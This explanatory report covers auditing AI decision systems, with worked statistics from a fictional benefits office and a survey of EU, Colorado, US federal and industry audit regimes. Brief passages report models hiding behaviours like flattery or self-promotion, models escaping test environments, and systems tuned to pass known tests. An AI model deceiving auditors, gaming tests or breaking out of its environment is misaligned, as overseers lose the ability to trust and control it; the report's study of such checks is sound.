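# Auditing AI systems for decision quality, bias, privacy and human control: what to measure and when to intervene

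## What an audit of an AI system measures

In an audit of an AI system, someone checks the system in a structured way against stated criteria and reports the result to others. The practice comes from accounting, where outside accountants examine a company's books so that investors and lenders can rely on them. AI systems pose a similar problem. A person who applies for a loan cannot see how the bank's scoring model works or how often it is wrong, and the bank may not know either if it bought the model from someone else. Auditors check the system on behalf of such people. They audit systems used in hiring, lending, medicine and public administration, and recently also the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

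### One month at a benefits office

A fictional government office receives 10,000 benefit claims each month. A language-model system (software built on a model that can read and write text) reviews each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A caseworker then signs the decision. The company that built the system is its provider, and the office, which uses it on people, is its deployer. The numbers are also fictional, and they are round so that anyone can check them by hand.

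The claimants belong to two demographic groups. Group A sends in 8,000 claims, and 800 of those are ineligible, meaning that under the rules the claimant should get nothing. Group B sends in 2,000, of which 400 are ineligible. The system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| Outcome of the recommendation | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refusal (ineligible, system recommends refusing) | 560 | 280 | 840 |
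| Wrongful refusal (eligible, system recommends refusing) | 360 | 80 | 440 |
| Right payment (eligible, system recommends paying) | 6,840 | 1,520 | 8,360 |
| Wrongful payment (ineligible, system recommends paying) | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| All claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

To fill in a table like this, someone has to know the correct answer for every claim, which auditors call the ground truth. No real office has that, so an auditor would need another source, perhaps experienced caseworkers who decide a random sample of claims again without seeing what the system recommended.

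The wrongful refusal rate is the share of eligible claims for which the system recommends refusal. In the table, this is 440 of 8,800 eligible claims, or 5%. Statisticians call this the false positive rate, where a "positive" is a case that the system flags. The rate is the same in both groups (360 / 7,200 in A and 80 / 1,600 in B).

Precision is the share of refusal recommendations that are right. The system recommends 1,280 refusals and 840 of them are right, so its precision is 65.6% and about one recommended refusal in three is a mistake. The 5% and the one in three describe the same 440 people as shares of different groups. Both figures are correct, so a minister could accurately quote the first and a claimants' charity the second.

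Precision also differs between the groups, at 60.9% in A (560 of 920) and 77.8% in B (280 of 360). Group A has nine eligible claims for every ineligible one and group B has only four, so the same 5% error rate makes wrongful refusals a larger share of all refusals in A.

### From criterion to intervention

A criterion is a requirement the system must meet, for instance that it rarely recommends refusing an eligible person. Because a criterion is stated in ordinary words and can't be computed, the auditor judges whether the system meets it by measuring a metric, here the wrongful refusal rate. A rate of 5% could be excellent or unacceptable, so the auditor also needs a threshold, the value at which the criterion counts as breached. If the office set the threshold at 6% before anyone looked at the data, the system passes this month with its 5% rate. Nothing yet justifies choosing 6% over 4%,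 and how to choose the threshold is a separate problem.

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that ties a breach to an action. For example, if the rate goes above 6% in any month, a second caseworker reads every refusal recommendation starting the following Monday. The action is called an intervention, and it can range from extra review to withdrawing the system.

Metrics, thresholds and triggers are separate things. An office can have a threshold but no trigger, in which case it reports a monthly rate of 9% and does nothing else. A trigger can also work without a metric. If the system puts one claimant's bank details into a letter to another, the office should act on that single event.

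Terminology varies. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses "acceptance criterion" for the required level of performance, such as a minimum accuracy, which is close to what this report calls a threshold. There is less disagreement about what makes a metric usable. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asks in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for metrics that are precise, consistent and reproducible, so that two people who measure the same system get the same number.

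An audit's verdict can depend on which criterion the auditor chooses. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and concluded that the tool was unfair to Black defendants. The developer relied on a different criterion, answering that its scores were calibrated across groups, which means roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in every group. The same dispute could arise at the benefits office, where the two groups have equal wrongful refusal rates but unequal precision.

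### Benchmarks, impact assessments and monitoring

An audit differs from a benchmark evaluation, the most common way to measure an AI system. In a benchmark evaluation, researchers run a model on a fixed set of test problems with known answers and publish the score, usually to compare models. The score alone doesn't show whether the system is good enough for a particular job. Owotogbe and colleagues treat a test result as one piece of evidence among several, including logs, documentation and monitoring data. The auditor has to judge whether all the evidence together supports a specific claim and identify the limits of that support. The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when its pictures contain visual noise of a stated severity. A test can show that the classifier meets this requirement, but not how well it works in fog.

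Developers can also cheat on benchmarks. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. For the benefits office, the more ordinary worry is that the provider's high score comes from tidy test questions about benefit law, while real claims arrive with missing payslips and bad handwriting.

An impact assessment usually comes before an audit, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually does it itself. The organisation lists who the system could harm and how, such as people who write in a second language or whose income changes every week. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by their results. An impact assessment can end without a verdict, for example in a ranked list of risks, but an audit must end in a determination,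 such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. An auditor can also check whether a recent impact assessment exists and was done well.

Continuous monitoring means keeping watch over a system while it is in use. A one-off audit cannot replace it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and people keep changing how they use them, so a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

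Vadlamani and colleagues go further and would turn auditing into a form of monitoring, with a running statistical estimate of the risk that a deployed system is breaking its constraints. That is reasonable given how fast the systems change, but the two jobs are still worth keeping separate. The office's own staff can check a dashboard every morning, while an auditor records a dated judgement for other people to use.

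### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues developed the criterion audit, a procedure modeled on financial auditing. An independent outsider evaluates a system against a set of criteria to determine whether it complies with a law or standard. Each criterion must be verifiable or observable and must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence, and the system has to satisfy all of them. For example, "rarely recommends refusing an eligible person" is too vague, but "the wrongful refusal rate, in a random sample of 2,000 claims that experienced caseworkers have decided again, is below 6%" would be acceptable.

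They also require the criteria to be standard and public, at least part of the results to be public, and the auditors to have accredited training. The audit's purpose must be to check compliance with a named framework, so that readers can compare one audit with another.

In the benefits office example, the auditor first scopes the system, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what it does and where it fits in the office's work. The office then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the documents are true, for example by watching staff recompute the 5% from the case files. The auditor then publishes a report that lists the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The office may see the report before publication to correct factual errors. The last step is a certificate that records the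 outcome.

In this version the office does the testing and the auditor checks the work, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. The alternative is direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests. This guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper where the organisation already has a competent internal audit team. Either way, the evidence must be both sufficient and appropriate. GAO uses sufficiency to mean the amount of evidence, and appropriateness to mean its relevance, validity and reliability. Thirty refusals that the office chose itself would be neither sufficient nor appropriate.

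Lam and colleagues have applied the framework to New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. One of their criteria concerns the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the best-treated group. If the ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify why the group is at a disadvantage. Other criteria are not numerical. One requires the company to have a person or committee accountable for bias risks, and a sub-criterion requires that they have real influence over changes to the product.

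They are critical of how this works in practice. A company complies with the New York law if its tool was audited within the past year and a summary is public, whatever the audit found. Little stops auditors from making their audits easy to win customers, or companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. All the authors work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, but if anything that makes their complaints about their own market more believable.

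### How much the auditor can see

What an auditor can find depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. At the benefits office, the auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in, say, the claimant's name. Grey-box access also provides some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to "refuse" and "pay". White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). It also lets the auditor train the model further and see what behaviour this reveals. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including code, documentation,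 training data and the provider's own test results.

Filling in the table above requires the last of these more than any of the others. The office's files show which of last month's claimants were eligible, while queries and weights do not. A black-box auditor could write test claims with known answers and measure the wrongful refusal rate on those, but real claims may look quite different.

In practice an organisation's own teams tend to have white-box access, by Vadlamani and colleagues' account, while regulators get grey or white and trusted outside auditors grey. Independent researchers, campaigners and users are left with the black box. Whether that matters is in dispute. Casper and colleagues argue that it does, because:

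- the possible inputs are far too many to try, so rare failures stay hidden;
- an auditor cannot tell the model apart from the filters around it;
- a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way;
- a developer who knows the test cases can patch the answers to exactly those.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a different but compatible position, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than opening up the model.

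Later experiments have found less benefit from deep access than one might expect. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an AI investigator, given different tools, identified hidden behaviours such as flattery or self-promotion in language models. The best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. White-box tools did help on some models, raising the success rate on one set from 40.2% to 46.9%, but had roughly no effect on another.

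Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight medical models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as an underestimated risk for some subgroup. In a blind test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. Access to the weights, which they tried on two of the unflawed models, barely improved its description of them, which reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the models' output with the weights and 94.7% without.

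These models had only 25 inputs each, though, which an auditor can probe fairly thoroughly. A system that reads free text has no such limit, so the first item on Casper and colleagues' list still applies to the benefits office. The stroke experiment also shows why an auditor's list of problems should not be taken at face value. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

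Access also limits how much trust a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception. They put the best current practice at level one and consider the top two levels infeasible for now. They add that when a company builds on someone else's model, an audit of that company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. The benefits office's provider is very likely in this position, renting its model from a larger developer.

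### Four questions about one system

An auditor of the benefits system would examine decision quality, fairness between groups, privacy and human control. For decision quality, the auditor would measure how often the recommendations are right and ask whether the office can accept 440 wrongful refusals and 360 wrongful payments a month. For fairness, the auditor would ask whether the system treats groups A and B alike, which depends on whether equal wrongful refusal rates or unequal precision should count. For privacy, the auditor would test whether anyone could get a claimant's personal data out of the system, or work out that a particular person's file was in its training data. For human control, the auditor would check how well caseworkers catch the system's errors before signing off. The table counts only recommendations. How many of the 440 wrongful refusals reach claimants depends on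 whether caseworkers notice them and have the time and authority to overrule them.

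## Where audit criteria come from: laws, standards and company commitments

If the benefits office wrote the criteria for its own audit, it could choose ones it would pass. Auditors therefore prefer outside criteria, such as laws, technical standards and companies' public promises. Most of these sources state duties in general terms, so someone has to turn them into tests before an auditor can use them.

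### Turning a duty into a test

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an auditor to measure. Two other provisions are easier to audit. The provider must test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the instructions for the benefits system state a wrongful refusal rate below 6%, an auditor can measure the rate on a sample of claims and check whether it is below that limit.

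But the provider chose the 6% limit itself. If it had promised 10%, a system that wrongly refuses 9% of eligible people would also pass. The auditor could object only that 10% is not "appropriate", which returns to the original problem of deciding what that word means.

An auditor can check a duty to keep logs for six months simply by asking for a log from five months ago. AI laws contain many deadlines, storage periods and maximum fines, but numerical limits on how often a system may be wrong, or how differently it may treat two groups, are rare. The best known is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines and the origin of the 0.8 impact ratio that Lam and colleagues use to audit hiring tools. Auditors who are short of time will tend to check the duties that are easy to verify, but meeting them is little evidence that the system makes good decisions.

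### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The Act calls a system high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. One of its annexes lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, so the office's system is on the list. A second group consists of AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the whole Act with this year's changes marked. For an auditor, the main duties are these:

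- Risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the work for as long as the system is in use. An auditor can ask for the file and see whether wrongful refusals appear in it.
- Data governance: training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. The Act doesn't say how large a gap between groups counts as a bias.
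- Logging: the system records events automatically, and the provider and deployer keep the logs for at least six months.
- Human oversight: the provider builds the system so that people can understand its limits, reverse its output and stop it. The deployer assigns competent people to do this. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.
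- Accuracy: the level must suit the system's purpose, and the provider declares it.
- Post-market monitoring: after the sale, the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs, following a written plan.
- Serious-incident reporting: the provider must tell a national authority about deaths, serious harm or breaches of fundamental-rights law within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner in the worst cases. A run of discriminatory refusals might qualify, while ordinary mistakes about payslips probably would not.

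A public office also has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

Almost none of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter and kept their original date, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rule defining those systems was also postponed.

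The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers older systems. If a system is on the market before the new date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a company could buy the same product years later and still be exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, so the benefits office could delay by up to 32 months if it installs its system in time. A bank with an old credit-scoring system has no such deadline, which gives it a reason to leave the system as it is.

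For a system built on a language model, an important question is whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should if the recommendations shift noticeably, but the provider has an incentive to argue that it doesn't.

The same regulation makes it easier to check for bias. To compare groups A and B, the office has to know who belongs to which. If the groups are ethnic, this is sensitive data, which EU privacy law normally forbids organisations from processing. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The reasoning is that organisations using AI systems can introduce bias too, with eligibility tools for public permits and licences given as an example.

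The organisation must meet six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the job. The organisation must limit re-use of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, control and document who has access, and keep it from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed the data. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the office from giving the file to an outside auditor. The auditor might have to watch the office's staff do the calculation instead, which is the indirect verification that Lam and colleagues describe.

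Article 4a permits the office, as a deployer, to run the comparison but does not require it. Only the provider has a duty to look for bias, and that duty starts in December 2027.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, and outside bodies are involved only for biometric uses. After the sale, national authorities can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. Fines for breaking the high-risk duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so the benefits office might pay nothing.

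If one corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead of the national authority. The Office can appoint outside auditors and charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The benefits system's provider probably rents its model, so the national authority would still supervise that system. The provider would also need a written agreement with the model's developer on information and technical access, and the 2026 regulation adds a fine for breaking that rule.

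### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required a risk-management programme, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, it also gave a safe harbour to companies that followed recognised standards. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit was pending. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, and the original law never took effect.

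The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including decisions on public benefits. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. That person can ask to correct wrong personal data, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

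All of these duties except the last part of the review are easy to audit, but none of them limits errors. If caseworkers signed all 440 wrongful refusals in a month, the office could still comply by sending 440 clear letters on time and reviewing the cases of those who ask. The letters would help some claimants, since someone who learns that the system misread a payslip can get it corrected. But the law depends on claimants noticing and complaining, whereas the 2024 act would have required the organisation to look for the problem itself. Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and courts are to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

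The law also does not cover tools that only summarise or organise files for a human, so the provider could avoid it by removing the pay-or-refuse recommendation and keeping the summary, which might steer the caseworker almost as much. A state office might also fall outside the law, which defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". That description better fits a contractor that processes claims for the state.

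Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030 the attorney general must give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's detailed rules are due by the same date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law. In early December 2026, neither the old law nor the new one is in operation.

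### The stop-use rule for US federal agencies

Since 2025, US federal agencies have had stricter rules than companies in Colorado. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memo M-25-21 that April. The memo classifies an AI use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human checks the output. It presumes that AI used in decisions on federal benefits is high-impact, so an agency that disagrees has to explain why in writing.

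For high-impact uses, the memo demands seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment;
- an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
- continued monitoring;
- training for the staff who operate the system;
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- a timely human review and a chance to appeal for the people affected;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

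Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". An agency has to test its system and describe the results it expects, but the memo doesn't set a threshold for failure. If an agency did the testing and someone signed to accept the risk, it complies whether its benefits system wrongly refuses 5% or 15% of eligible people.

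The memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or get in the way of critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can. An agency without access to the vendor's model itself may test it by sending queries, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor is testing its own model.

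*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026), a law review history, traces the memo and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy by campaigners, companies and academics. So the idea of minimum practices survived a change of government, perhaps because the practices are procedures for agencies to follow, and procedures are easier to agree on than error rates.

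### Six AI companies and their auditors

The newest source of criteria is a set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page, calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

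CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same January date. None of these deadlines has passed yet.

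The promised audits concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they should not reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the concern about break-ins to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had got out of test environments. An auditor working under the accord would not check for wrongful refusals or unequal treatment. The benefits office might still gain a little, because its system could run on a model from one of these companies.

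Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will write the standards together. The plan meets Lam and colleagues' requirement that a criterion audit have an outside auditor, but not their requirement for standard public criteria. One company's auditor could therefore approve controls that another's would reject, and readers could not compare the two reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

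### The four regimes compared

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado SB 26-189 | OMB M-25-21 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State in early December 2026 | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force | Signed, auditors due by 31 December |
| Decision quality | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fairness between groups | Yes, as a search for bias | Only through older discrimination laws | Yes, in the impact assessment and monitoring | No |
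| Privacy | Mostly through separate EU privacy law | Information on data used, and correction | Yes, in the impact assessment and monitoring | No |
| Human control | Yes, as a design and staffing duty | Human review after an unfavourable decision | Yes, with appeals | Only as controls on what models can do |
| Limit on errors or group gaps | None, but the provider declares accuracy | None | None | None |
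| Who checks | Usually the provider, then public authorities | Attorney general | The agency, which reports to OMB | Company team, outside auditor, board committee |
| After a breach | Correction, withdrawal or fines | Usually 60 days to fix it, then possible court action | The agency stops using the AI, unless it has a waiver | No legal consequence |

### Who should choose the number

EU lawmakers left the details to standards bodies, private organisations whose committees write technical specifications. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write "harmonised standards". If a company follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

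This makes sense because the Act covers exam marking, border control and lifts, and no single error rate would be acceptable for all of them. A cancer test that wrongly alarms 5% of healthy people may be very good, while a face-recognition system that wrongly stops 5% of travellers would cause severe delays at an airport. An error rate also means little until someone specifies the test cases, the sample size and how to establish the correct answers, and engineers do that better than a parliament. They can also revise a standard without passing a new law.

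The European Union cites late standards as one of the main reasons it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. Unelected standards committees therefore helped delay a law that an elected parliament had passed. The Commission can write its own specifications instead, but those were also late.

Even a standard published on time may not set an acceptable error rate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A benefits office could meet all of these requirements and be certified with a wrongful refusal rate of either 5% or 15%. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a technical standard for government AI in 2025 that covers the system itself more closely, from design through testing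 and monitoring to decommissioning. That gives an auditor more to check, but how many mistakes a benefits office may make is still a matter of benefits policy.

That is the more serious objection. A stricter system than the office's would cut the 360 wrongful payments and add to the 440 wrongful refusals, and a more lenient one would do the opposite. Engineers can measure both errors, but they have no special authority to say how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Standards committees also tend to attract people whose employers can pay for their time, and few benefit claimants have such an employer.

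A law could deal with much of this without setting a number itself. It could require the office to choose its threshold before testing, publish it with reasons, and defend it to a regulator or court. The AI Act does part of this by requiring thresholds in advance, but it requires them from the provider, which sells the same product to many offices and should not decide how many eligible people a country turns away. The office, or the minister responsible for it, can at least be questioned in public about that choice.

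## Decision quality: accuracy, calibration and the cost of errors

The auditor needs a number to compare with the threshold, whoever sets it. Accuracy, the share of recommendations that are right, can make a system look more useful than it is. The benefits system got 9,200 of the month's 10,000 claims right, so it is 92% accurate. But 8,800 of the claimants are eligible, so an office that paid everyone without the system would be right 88% of the time. The system reads every payslip, yet it improves on that by only four percentage points.

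Accuracy also measures predictions, such as "this person probably earns too much", rather than the decisions the office bases on them. The quality of a decision depends partly on what happens to the claimant when the prediction is wrong. Accuracy counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as one mistake each, although a wrongful refusal can leave a claimant without rent money for a month.

### What a mistake costs

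Suppose a wrongful payment does one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal does c units. In a month the system makes 440 wrongful refusals and 360 wrongful payments, which adds up to 440c + 360 units. An office that pays everyone never refuses an eligible person, but it pays all 1,200 ineligible ones, which makes 1,200 units. The system therefore does more harm than paying everyone when

440c + 360 > 1,200

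Subtracting 360 from both sides and dividing by 440 gives c > 840/440, or about 1.9.

| Harm of a wrongful refusal (c) | System | Paying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 1.9 | about 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 2,560 | 1,200 |

The two policies treat 8,720 of the claims identically. They differ only on the 1,280 that the system would refuse, where 840 right refusals each save one unit and 440 wrongful ones each cost c. So the comparison depends on the system's precision and on nothing else. With 65.6% of its refusals right and 34.4% wrong, the system is worth having only if c is below 65.6/34.4, which is 1.9 again. (The break-even is about 1.6 in group A and 3.5 in group B, so the system could be worth using for one group and not the other.)

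The value of c is probably above 1.9, since it seems hard to argue for anything below 2. A wrongful payment costs the office some money, part of which it may get back. A wrongly refused claimant may have to find rent and food money for weeks, even if an appeal succeeds. How to choose c is a question for the thresholds, but the office may be a poor judge of it. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the two mistakes in lending hurt different parties: the lender loses money on bad loans, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. Like the lender, the benefits office loses money on the 360 wrongful payments, and it may never hear about most of the 440 wrongful refusals.

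Paying everyone is a baseline, not a serious proposal, because people with no entitlement would soon hear about it and the 1,200 would grow. The calculation also treats recommendations as final. If caseworkers overturned 110 of the 440 wrongful refusals and upheld all the correct ones, the break-even would rise to 840/330, or about 2.5.

### Does 70% mean 70%?

The office could also keep the system and refuse fewer people, but for that it needs the probability p that each claim is ineligible. Suppose a wrongful refusal does c times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Refusing does harm only if the claimant is eligible, so its expected harm is c(1 − p). Paying does harm only if the claimant is ineligible, so its expected harm is p. Refusing is therefore less harmful when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, this threshold is about 83%.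 For a claim at 70%, "ineligible" is the right prediction, but paying is still the better decision.

For this rule to work well, the probabilities need to be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability of being ineligible are in fact ineligible. If only 70% of the claims given a 90% probability are ineligible, the office will refuse people it should have paid, even if it follows the rule exactly.

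*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes how to turn calibration into a pass-or-fail test. Its recipes apply to forecasts that give a range for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the tester counts how often the true value falls inside the range. The same counting works for yes-or-no cases. At the benefits office, experienced caseworkers could make fresh decisions on 200 claims that the system rated 90% likely to be ineligible. If the system is calibrated, about 180 of them should be ineligible, though the exact number will vary by chance. For a calibrated system, the binomial distribution puts the count between roughly 172 and 188 in 95% of samples. If the caseworkers find only 165 ineligible claims, the auditor can conclude that the system is overconfident when it gives 90%, because a calibrated system would produce a count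 that low in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

The auditor would then repeat the count at 80%, 70% and so on, and each extra count adds a chance of a false alarm. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing the test at each of ten levels, it would fail at least one about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of levels, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.5%, and the count of 165 still fails at that threshold.

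Valentin suggests two changes to the test for systems where mistakes are dangerous. The first is to fail only overconfident systems and let overcautious ones pass. For the benefits office, that would mean failing a system that overstates how likely people are to be ineligible, because this leads to wrongful refusals. An auditor more worried about public money would test for the opposite error. The second is to set a tolerance in advance, such as two percentage points. Without one, a test on 100,000 checked claims would fail a system that is right 89.5% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a difference too small to matter.

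A calibrated system can still be useless. One that gave every claim a 12% chance of being ineligible would be calibrated, because 1,200 of the 10,000 claims are ineligible, but it would not help the office distinguish one claim from another. A system can also be calibrated on average while it is overconfident about self-employed people and underconfident about everyone else. No finite sample can show that the probabilities are right for each claim, so the auditor has to check calibration in subgroups that matter and are large enough to give reliable estimates.

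### Running the same claim twice

Unlike older scoring formulas, language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same claim could get "pay" on Monday and "refuse" on Tuesday. Their decisions can also depend on details irrelevant to benefit law, such as the order of the attached documents.

An auditor can test this by running the same claim through the system ten times, then with the claimant's statement reworded, and then with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the date format or the employer's name. Someone has to check that the rewording kept the meaning and that the detail is irrelevant. For example, moving the claimant to the next street should not affect the decision, but adding a child to the household might. The auditor should also use the live system's settings, because a provider can turn the randomness down for a test.

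These checks reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If the system recommends refusing a claim in three runs out of ten, either the three refusals or the seven payments are wrong, so at least three of the ten answers are wrong. Suppose an auditor runs 500 claims ten times each, and 60 of them split three to seven while the rest get the same answer every time. At least 180 of the 5,000 answers, or 3.6%, are then wrong. The same reasoning applies when only irrelevant details are changed, since the right answer stays the same.

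Checking whether a system gives the same answer each time it runs a claim gives only a minimum error rate, because a system that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent and still wrong about the valid claims. The provider can also hide inconsistency by running each claim several times and taking the majority answer, which makes the output steadier but not necessarily more correct. It would probably be better to pass claims that get conflicting answers to a caseworker.

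### Outcomes that nobody sees

Measuring more than this minimum requires knowing the right answers, and often the decision itself prevents anyone from learning them. D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, once consulted for a company exploring machine learning for small-loan decisions. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

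Researchers call this common problem "selective labels", because the correct answers ("labels") exist only for cases that people decided in a certain way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Courts use risk tools to predict whether defendants will fail to appear for trial or commit another crime, but when a judge jails someone before trial, nobody can see what that person would have done if released.

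Suppose the benefits office tests the system on 10,000 files that caseworkers decided before it was introduced, and in 300 of them the caseworker refused a claim that the system would have paid. If all 300 claimants were eligible, the system would have avoided 300 of the caseworkers' mistakes, and if none were, it would have made 300 mistakes that the caseworkers avoided. The difference between their numbers of mistakes is therefore uncertain by 600, and studying the other 9,700 files won't narrow that range.

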